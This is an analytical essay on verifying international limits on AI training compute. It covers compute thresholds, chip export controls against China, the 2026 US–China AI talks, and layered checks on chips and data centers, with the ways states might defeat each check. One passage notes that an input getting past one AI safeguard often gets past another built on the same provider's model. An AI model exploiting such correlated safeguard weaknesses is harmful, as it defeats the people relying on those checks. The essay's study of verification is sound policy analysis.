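To keep controlling the same capability, a treaty would have to lower its threshold over time. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over four years. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that each reduction brings in more actors and makes enforcement more expensive. They suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow the fall, but nobody has measured how much this would help.

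Domestic regulators face the opposite pressure, to raise the threshold. Ansari reports that the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold every 20 months, and ordinary models pass a fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

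The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but by April 2026 it hadn't committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In California, the Department of Technology can advise on redefining who is covered, but the legislature has to make any change.

The pressures to raise and to lower the threshold come from different goals. The EU wants to identify the most advanced models at any given time, and the Commission says explicitly that this is not a fixed level of capability. A treaty against dangerous models would target a fixed level, since a model that can help design a weapon is no safer once better models exist. Parties that agreed on 10^26 operations could still disagree next year about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

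### Are compute thresholds a good filter?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for compute thresholds. It argues that training compute tracks capability and risk better than other simple measures, and that developers can estimate it before training begins. Outsiders can also check it more easily than a test score, which depends on how someone ran the test. But the paper recommends thresholds only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs.

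Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She wrote that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small recent models often outperform much larger, older ones. A training threshold also misses improvements developers make after training, such as giving a model tools or more time to work on each answer. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does, additional measures of risk, and clear rules for counting FLOP.

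The EU has since dealt with part of this criticism. The guidelines supply incomplete counting rules, and a developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. It must provide the evidence and follow the rules while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because those don't remove the underlying capability. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which matters for efficient or distilled models.

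Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. As an alternative to a fixed threshold, it proposes one set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, which would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable but suit a treaty badly, because the threshold would rise whenever someone trained a bigger model, and the parties would have to know the size of every rival's largest run.

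The importance of Hooker's objections depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers only a notification, catching a harmless model just creates some paperwork, and officials can look for dangerous small models in other ways. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would stop many harmless projects and could still miss a specialized biology model below the limit. The case for using compute thresholds is therefore much stronger for disclosure than for prohibition.

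### One rule, mutual recognition or one reporting form

Under full harmonization, every party would use the same threshold, counting rules and duties. New York's move to California's definition shows that two states with similar aims can harmonize quickly. It would be harder for the United States and China, because each would gain from a threshold that covered its rival's training runs but not its own, and they would have to renegotiate regularly as the threshold became outdated.

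Mutual recognition would let each party keep its own rules and accept compliance with the other's. New York already allows a limited form of this. Davis Polk reports that a state office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting incidents. Recognition saves companies work, but it doesn't help where only one party's rules apply. A developer that trains a model with 5 x 10^25 FLOP has duties for it in the EU but none under California's SB 53, so the EU would have no Californian filing to recognize. Between rivals, recognition would also require each government to trust the other's enforcement, and verification is supposed to replace that kind of trust.

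A shared reporting form would require less agreement. Each developer would report the type and number of its chips, their running time and utilization, and the number format. It would list the computation for each stage separately, including synthetic data, reinforcement learning and abandoned runs, and name any teacher or parent model. Each government could then apply its own threshold. For the invented model, the same form would give 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP under the EU's rules and a different total under a stricter treaty. If the parties changed their rules, they could recalculate the totals from old reports.

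Parts of such a form already exist. An EU notification gives total compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explains how the developer estimated it. Some exporters must send American officials monthly reports listing each product, its TPP and the quantity, according to the National Law Review. Neither is enough alone, since the EU form needn't identify every chip and the American reports don't show what the chips are used to compute.

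The parties would still need to agree on a minimum run size for reporting. They could set it below the lowest threshold any of them uses, because reporting alone restricts nobody. A very low minimum, however, would produce thousands of filings. Developers would object that utilization and the split of compute between stages are trade secrets. A neutral body could hold the full reports and tell each government only whether a run had passed that government's threshold.

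A better reporting form would separate the number of chips and the hours they ran, which inspectors can check with registries and sensors, from judgments about which work counts. Self-reported figures could still be false. Rival states could begin exchanging such reports without agreeing on a limit. To ban runs above a certain size, they would have to agree on one limit and one way of counting. Otherwise, each could accuse the other of a violation that the other's own rules did not recognize.

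## Does denying chips to rivals cost their consent to inspection?

The United States withholds advanced chips from China, but any check inside Chinese data centers would need China's agreement. Export controls could therefore undermine verification. The argument that they do has five premises:

1. A verifier needs a rival's consent to check what its chips compute.
2. The rival will consent only if it gains something.
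3. Denying it chips takes away a gain that it could have had.
4. Denial shows hostile intent, and few governments admit inspectors from a hostile state.
5. Inspectors would find out which foreign parts the rival still depends on, and the denying state could block those next.

If all five hold, each new restriction makes an agreement on inspections less likely.

### How well the premises hold

The need for rivals' consent to inspection is hard to dispute. Governments can search for large computing sites without permission, but they can't tell from outside what a chip is computing. The UN Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after the Gulf War, but nobody expects to impose them on China.

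The gain from accepting inspection doesn't have to be chips, however. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, and each got the destruction of the other's missiles in return. At the time, Western governments were still withholding advanced computers and machine tools from the Soviet bloc through a joint embargo. This is the best historical evidence that denial and inspection can coexist. The parallel is imperfect because China wants some of the chips that inspectors would count, whereas the Soviet Union wasn't asking to buy the American missiles its inspectors counted.

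Withholding chips can also give a government a concession to offer, which it would not have if it already sold them freely. Trump and Xi made a trade of this kind in October 2025. Washington paused an expansion of its export control list, and China paused new restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic products need, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). The American measure, the 50% Affiliates Rule, would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the pause in November 2026 to January 10, 2027.

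So denying chips to a rival removes the gain only if the denying government refuses to trade the restrictions away. American officials do refuse, saying that export controls are not up for negotiation with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*.

Chinese officials describe the controls as hostile. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accuses Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries and interfering in its trade with other countries. But a further restriction may do little to change Beijing's view of American intentions. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, considers it settled that the United States has chosen strategic competition and that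 summits won't change this.

Some Chinese observers also attribute new restrictions to American domestic politics. Chen Hong of East China Normal University said in the Global Times article *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* that political pressure and power struggles between departments drove the November rule on remote access to chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that officials in Beijing also see these divisions, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. If she is right, China might respond to a restriction by courting Trump instead of breaking off talks.

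The fear that inspections would expose targets for enforcement is more concrete. If inspectors recorded the type of memory in every Ascend chip at a Huawei cluster, their government could work out how many chips depended on smuggled memory, then go after the smugglers. The serial numbers of smuggled Nvidia chips would lead back to the sellers. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard professor of science and technology studies, told the Los Angeles Times she doubted that China would want a discussion that jeopardized the supply networks it had built.

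Careful design can reduce this exposure. A sealed power sensor doesn't record who made a chip's memory, and a neutral body could keep the serial numbers and report only whether the totals matched. But a full chip registry shared with Washington would be close to a list of targets. This premise is therefore a much stronger reason to refuse some kinds of inspection than others.

### When would a state accept?

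The following table uses invented numbers for illustration. A state that accepts inspection gains 2 points from limits on its rival and loses 4 by exposing its secrets and supply lines. Foreign chips are worth 5 points to a state that can't make good ones itself, and 1 point to a state that can. A state that refuses inspection and gets no foreign chips scores 0.

| Foreign suppliers sell it chips | It can't make its own | It makes its own |
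|---|---|---|
| Never | Accept −2, refuse 0: **refuses** | Accept −2, refuse 0: **refuses** |
| Only if it accepts inspection | Accept 3, refuse 0: **accepts** | Accept −1, refuse 0: **refuses** |
| Whether or not it accepts | Accept 3, refuse 5: **refuses** | Accept −1, refuse 1: **refuses** |

The state accepts when:

**gain from limits on the rival + value of the chips it gets only by accepting > cost of exposure**

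Selling chips unconditionally and never selling them both fail because accepting inspection doesn't change how many chips the state gets. Denial may work even less well than the table shows, because a state that expects inspectors to look for its weak points will rate the harm from exposure above 4.

Once the state makes its own chips, the offer of foreign ones is worth too little to change its decision. But it would accept inspection in all six cases if sealed devices cut the harm from exposure from 4 points to 1, or if a serious AI accident raised the value it places on limiting its rival from 2 points to 5.

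China falls between the two columns. It makes its own chips, but Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. The value of an offer also depends on which chips it includes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Chinese orders for the H200 were few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese companies' efforts to rent and smuggle Blackwell chips suggest that an offer of those would be worth much more.

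### Deny, trade, relax or bargain

Bessent is the most prominent supporter of keeping the lead and denying chips to rivals. The Los Angeles Times reports that he spent months pushing for tighter controls before the November rule. He argues that a technological lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, describes the American aim as managing risks jointly while keeping the advantage.

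A supporter of chip denial could argue that it will eventually make consent to inspection easier to get. According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. If he is right, a wider gap might make China readier to accept limits. But it would also give Washington less reason to admit Chinese inspectors to data centers in Texas, as a reciprocal agreement would require.

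Trump and Xi have already bargained with export controls, although American officials now rule this out for chips. After the 2025 truce, Trump expected to renegotiate the deal every year. Garcia Herrero thinks Chinese negotiators should lobby the friendlier members of Trump's team before the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. The risk for verification is that Washington trades its controls for something other than inspections. The 2025 pause helped secure rare earths but brought no inspections. Congress could also keep Blackwell chips out of any near-term deal by passing the AI Overwatch Act.

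Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both favor selling American chips to China, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump has made the main argument for relaxing the controls: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". But he wants to sell China only older chips, and said he would accept selling none.

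Selling chips to China could keep it dependent on American hardware for longer, and so prolong American leverage. But the United States doesn't use that leverage if it sells without conditions. It's also unclear how much the sales would slow Huawei.

The remaining policy is to offer chips in return for inspection. In the version Belfield proposes, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

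### Chips for inspections

The model for this bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, countries with nuclear technology promised to help them use it for peaceful purposes. Members may supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only if it is under safeguards, which makes inspection a condition of supply.

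Offering chips in return for consent to inspection would be riskier than offering reactor fuel. A state has to enrich ordinary reactor fuel much further before using it in a bomb, but it can move a chip bought for weather forecasting to a forbidden training run the same day.

China also differs from the states that took the nuclear bargain because it already has its own hardware. India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, is a closer parallel. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India after it promised to put more of its civilian reactors under IAEA inspection, though its military sites stayed closed to inspectors. A similar deal with China might open data centers that use imported Nvidia chips but leave out Huawei-based sites such as Horinger. It would give both sides practice with inspections but would not enforce a limit on training runs.

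Each side would also worry about being cheated. The buyer could expel the inspectors once it had installed the chips, and the seller could stop deliveries once its inspectors had seen what they wanted. The usual remedy is to deliver the chips in installments, each after a successful inspection.

The installments would have to be large to interest China. An offer worth half of Huawei's expected output for 2026 would mean delivering 110,000 H100-equivalents each quarter. The first delivery alone could support nearly four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, so the seller would take a substantial risk before knowing whether the arrangement worked.

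Renting would be safer for the supplier, which would keep control of the chips, but that control would make rented chips less attractive to China than chips of its own. American policy is also moving away from renting. The November rule restricts such rentals, and Trump said on November 20 that he would not let American companies build data centers abroad.

### The talks of 2026

Xi suggested AI as an area for cooperation when he met Trump in October 2025, and the two met again in Beijing in May 2026. On July 24, the Chinese Foreign Ministry offered to carry out the presidents' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026).

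Washington had tightened its chip controls in the meantime. In June, He Yongqian, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, accused the United States of abusing export controls, as Yan (2026) reported in *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*. The two countries still held their first official AI dialogue of the year in September, during a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

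The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led that dialogue. Both men also handle economic relations between the two countries, which makes it hard to keep export controls out of the conversation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security expects Chinese officials to bring up the controls whatever the Americans say.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both agreements appear in the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and in the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

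The channel needs more work before it is useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other.

In October China's Commerce Ministry condemned an American order telling civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. In the same statement, the ministry still urged Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

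The strongest test came on November 16, when the Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule hours before Bessent left for Asia and three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), but the summit went ahead.

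### What came out of Shenzhen

The joint document from Shenzhen, a declaration by China, Russia and the United States, promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The public record on AI has no signed text, only separate statements that don't fully match.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| September: AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| September: the term "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice | Both sides agreed to use it |
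| Shenzhen: military AI | AI should stay under human control | No major military operation without human involvement |
| Shenzhen: rules for AI | More communication and cooperation | "Joint guardrails", with no details |
| Inspection of chips or data centers | None reported | None reported |

The two governments can describe the same meeting differently, as a minor difference over terminology shows. The White House said both had agreed to say "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

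The military agreement is the most specific result from Shenzhen, but the evidence for it is Bessent's word. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, says the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new agreement.

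Trump announced the guardrails himself. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations for safety, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. The Chinese embassy's statement that day called for better communication and coordination to prevent AI's security risks. That is compatible with shared rules but doesn't commit China to any.

China did not retaliate immediately. On November 24 it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a ban it had first imposed in response to earlier chip controls. The new suspension lasts only until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), whereas the previous one lasted about a year. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026)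 explains that the shorter period brings the suspension into line with other parts of the truce, which expire on January 10. China can therefore still retaliate soon if it dislikes how Washington enforces the rule.

United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue was set for the 27th, apparently of November, but it is unconfirmed whether the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

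### Did the chip rule cost anything?

In 2026, Washington tightened chip controls before the September talks and again before Shenzhen, and China kept talking both times. This is evidence against the claim that tighter controls end all cooperation on AI. But China gives up very little by discussing AI risks, while inspection could expose its supply networks and military projects. Neither side is known to have proposed inspections, so the talks don't show whether tighter controls made China less willing to accept them.

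Export controls are only one explanation for the modest results. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejects arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he cites the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of the data needed for such negotiations. Both problems would remain if Washington lifted all its export controls.

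China's mild response is just as hard to interpret. China may have found the rule tolerable, may have held back to save the trade truce, or may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule after the grace period ends in February. The rule also followed a scandal over alleged Chinese spying around Nvidia's chief executive, which increased the pressure on Washington to act and soured relations independently of the rule. Because the evidence covers only one pair of countries over one year, and several causes changed together, nobody can tell what China would have agreed to without the rule.

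Washington would learn more from a small, specific offer than from another summit. It could offer a batch of chips that China wants for one data center, on condition that inspectors may count the chips and install sealed power sensors. If China refused, American officials would learn that chips alone aren't enough to secure access on those terms. If it accepted, they could ask for the same access at a second site without offering chips, and see whether China still agreed.

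## What would an agreement based on transparency achieve?

Any single check on a rival's chips can fail, so the value of an agreement based on transparency depends on how well several checks work together and on how governments respond when one of them finds something.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. Each layer would, in principle, cover every way of cheating, from misreporting a training run to hiding a cluster, so a state would have to get past all six to cheat unnoticed.

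| Layer | How it could expose a violation | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of the code and data it used | Exploit a flaw in the chip |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Encrypt the data or send it by another route |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Readings don't fit the declared work | Hide work within the margin of error |
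| Whistleblower programs | An employee reports the violation | Use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Employees contradict the declaration or one another | Coach them to lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, hackers or intercepted messages reveal the project | Strengthen counterintelligence |

The last three layers work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit a nearby building guarded by the verifier, where they could compare their employer's declarations with what they know of their own work. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

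### How the odds combine

If checks fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one catches a violation is:

**1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)**

Each *p* is the chance that one check catches a violation. If three independent checks each catch 50% of violations, all three miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of them, so together they catch 87.5%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies miss rates in the same way for safeguards on AI systems, but warns that the result is wrong when safeguards share a weakness. For example, an input that gets past one safeguard will also get past another that uses a model from the same provider.

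Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state has found a weakness that defeats every treaty check. If each check still catches half of all violations overall, it must catch 62.5% of them when the weakness is absent. Three checks together then catch 0.8 × (1 − 0.375³), or 76%, of violations.

| Chance of a shared weakness | Three checks | Six checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% | 89% |
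| 20% | 76% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |

If there is a 20% chance that all the checks share a weakness, they cannot catch more than 80% of violations, however many there are. With three checks in place, halving that chance to 10% improves detection more than adding three more checks.

Baker and colleagues' layers share several weaknesses. All the technical layers monitor AI chips, so they would miss a violation that used thousands of consumer devices. The network taps and power sensors may both send their data to the same trusted cluster for analysis. If AI takes over most AI engineering, fewer people will know about a violation, which weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

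Some layers also protect others. For example, a state that wants to tamper with its chips needs hardware experts and technicians, any of whom could reveal the tampering.

Adding checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags an honest state in 5% of years, three checks will produce at least one false alarm in 14% of years, and six checks in 26%.

The formula also applies only to checks for the same kind of cheating, since extra checks on declared clusters do not help detect a hidden one.

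### What nobody has built yet

Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

The security of today's chips is a poor starting point. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies that it and its competitor AMD use for confidential computing and for confirming that hardware is genuine. Designers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuitry after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

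A network tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so it would have to record a random sample or analyze the data immediately. For power sensors, researchers still need a way to predict how efficiently a declared job should run and how much power it should draw. The most precise monitoring might also require a separate device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

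Little money has gone into this work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the sealed processors that would inspect a chip's traffic. That is enough to buy about 137 H100s at $30,000 each. Funders announced another $2 to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs, then attacks by world-class security experts, and only then mass production.

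Whistleblower programs and interviews need none of this technology.

### Who would join, and who would inspect?

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, and their draft treaty would stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Belfield proposes four institutions that could grow one after another:

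- domestic regulation of large training runs
- an international agency to monitor that regulation
- an agreement to export advanced chips only to states the agency has certified
- a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training together

A much more modest option would be for states to exchange declarations of how many chips they have, of what type and where. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did this for nuclear weapons under some treaties, and checked each other's declarations by satellite and inspection. Under other treaties they relied only on satellites and presumably spies, according to Baker's 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*.

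| Proposal | Members | Obligations | Inspector | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | United States and China at first, eventually all states | Stop large training runs, keep clusters above 16 H100s at monitored sites, restrict some research | A technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Diplomacy, sanctions, then disrupting the project |
| Belfield's domestic rules | One state and its companies | Assess risks before training, report data centers, test models | National regulators and auditors | Stop the run, penalize the company, withhold chips |
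| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | States that regulate frontier AI | Meet common standards and accept monitoring | The agency | No imports of advanced chips |
| Exchange of declarations | Two or more states | Declare chips and sites | Each other, by satellite at first | Ask for an explanation, then suspend declarations or other restraints |

Denying chips to non-members remains important in the two larger schemes. Scher and colleagues would bar non-members from owning or operating chips that could lead to superintelligence, and Belfield describes access to chips as a key incentive for joining all four institutions. That incentive weakens once a state can make its own chips. The exchange of declarations is the only option in the table that doesn't require anyone to control the chip supply.

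The agreement would also be weak by the usual standards of arms control. According to Uppsala University (2026), the credibility of verification depends on how many inspection methods a treaty has, how much access inspectors get, whether they are independent, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. A bare exchange of declarations would score badly on most of these.

In another analysis of past treaties, Uppsala University (2026) finds that states most often inspect each other, while some treaties create a new inspection body or use an existing one. It suggests combining these approaches in three layers for an AI treaty. Baker and colleagues note that states may trust a third party more than another state not to steal secrets, but that a third party lacks a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other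 countries to conduct interviews.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for their treaty, so they propose a staged approach that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. An exchange of declarations could be the first stage, but its success would not show that states would later accept a ban.

### What is knowledge worth when nobody can be cut off?

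Transparency can still be useful between states that make their own chips. One benefit is warning time, the interval between discovering a forbidden run and its completion:

**warning time = time needed for the run − time needed to notice it**

A run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s would take about 100 days, so if inspectors took 30 days to notice it, other states would have about 70 days' warning before it finished. A run ten times as large on 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days, which would give them about 260 days' warning with the same detection time. A cluster the size of Colossus 2 could finish the smaller run in under three days, before inspectors noticed it.

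Scher and colleagues recognize this problem in their own treaty, which lets members keep their chips. Dismantling chips and factories might lengthen the time a state needs to a decade or more, but would also sacrifice the benefits of existing AI.

Baker and colleagues think other states could use the warning to prepare defenses. For instance, if a rival is about to have a model that is very good at finding security flaws, they could hurry to repair their software. This wouldn't stop the rival from getting the model, but the model would do less damage.

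A clean inspection can also reassure a government that its rival is keeping its promises. Suppose the government thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is cheating. If checks that would catch 87.5% of cheating find nothing, that chance falls to about 5%. If the checks share a weakness and would catch only 60%, it falls to about 15%. These figures assume the checks never raise false alarms.

Whether 5% or 15% is low enough is a political decision. War on the Rocks describes the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Instruments of the time couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and neither side's number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

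Better information could also change domestic politics, though not necessarily in favor of caution. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists appear to have turned Congress away from AI regulation by arguing that strict rules would give America's lead to China. Verified evidence would weaken that argument if it showed that China was holding back, but strengthen it if it showed that China was building faster than expected.

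Finally, declarations let states match each other's restraint. One state could promise to postpone a very large training run for six months if the other did the same, and each could check that the other had kept its promise before extending its own. Without a way to check, the more cautious state would risk being the only one to wait, and falling behind.

### What happens after a violation?

The strongest objection to transparency is that detection may not lead to any response. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that governance without enforcement "is ignored". Iran's exclusion of IAEA inspectors is an example.

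An agreement can at least settle the early steps in advance. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier could ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, then investigate the suspicious site more closely. It could next ask for access that the agreement normally forbids, or demand that the state switch off some clusters during the investigation. The other parties could also impose part of a penalty before they had full proof, so that a state couldn't hide a large violation among many doubtful ones.

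The parties would also need to know who was responsible for a violation. If a company breaks the rules on rented chips, its cloud provider and government should normally notice before foreign inspectors do. Baker and colleagues suggest treating their failure to report it as a sign that they were involved.

Responses to a proven violation include sanctions, export controls, an end to security guarantees, cyberattacks and even military strikes. Sanctions against the United States or China would be expensive for everyone, and an attack on either could start a war far worse than the violation. A large state could reasonably doubt that others would take such steps.

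The most believable response to a violation is for the other parties to abandon their own restraint, because this needs no vote and no control over the violator's chips. The threat of this deters a state only if the state values its rivals' restraint more than the head start it would gain by cheating. If one more training run could give it a decisive lead, the threat would fail. Matching the violation would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

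So the objection is correct about a state that is willing to lose the agreement, but too strong for one that benefits from it. Transparency can protect an agreement only while both sides still want it.

### Targets and incumbents

Shared declarations could also cause harm. An enemy could use a list of data centers to choose targets, a risk for which Baker and colleagues suggest physical protection and deterrence. They also point out that information about who owns chips is less sensitive than information about how they are used, which would include model weights and algorithms. States worried about theft could therefore begin by declaring only ownership.

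Inspection could also strengthen the largest owners. Suppose, for illustration, that complying costs any large site $10 million a year. That is about 1% of the price of the chips needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but about 0.02% of the price of enough H100s to match Colossus 2.

Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would affect much smaller owners. A university with 20 would have to move some or put the whole cluster under monitoring, and renting space from a large cloud company might be the easiest solution. Their treaty would also give the United States and China the only initial seats on its governing council. They argue that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, but that offers little reassurance to a state that would have no vote either way.

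Baker and colleagues propose reducing these risks by inspecting only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A higher threshold for inspection would spare small owners, but it would let a cheating state do more computing without being inspected.

### Are governments moving toward transparency?

One rough way to find out is to sort the main measures of 2025 and 2026 by what they do.

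| Main effect | Adopted, announced or taking effect | Before Congress in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | US checks on foundries' customers; US warning against using Ascend chips; US rule on remote access | AI Overwatch Act; Match Act |
| Conditions on use or sale | US terms for selling H200s to China; South Korea's AI Basic Act | None |
| Transparency | EU guidelines for general-purpose models; California's SB 53; New York's amended RAISE Act; the US–China channel for AI incidents; Nvidia's tracking of some overseas customers' chips | Chip Security Act |

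Of the ten measures in the middle column, five mainly require or promise information, three deny access and two set conditions. The table leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule because the United States dropped it before companies had to comply.

Most of the information goes to a regulator in the developer's own market, which weakens the apparent lead for transparency. Nvidia's customers report to an American supplier, which has promised to share information with the US government. Only the incident channel connects two rivals, and it covers accidents, not chips or training runs. None of the ten gives a state a way to check a rival's hardware.

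The result also depends on how the measures are sorted. Nvidia's tracking helps enforce export controls, so it could count as denial, which would make the tally four to four. The remote-access rule denies computing power to Chinese companies, but it also requires some exporters to file monthly reports. A simple count also gives nonbinding EU guidelines the same weight as a rule aimed at most of the known overseas capacity that Chinese tenants use.

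The list is mostly American and would miss any unpublished Chinese measures. It also can't show a trend without a similar count for earlier years. Disclosure isn't new, since the United States was already asking developers to report very large training runs in 2023. The count is reasonable evidence that governments want more information about AI developed or sold in their own markets, but it is no evidence that rival states are starting to open their data centers to each other.
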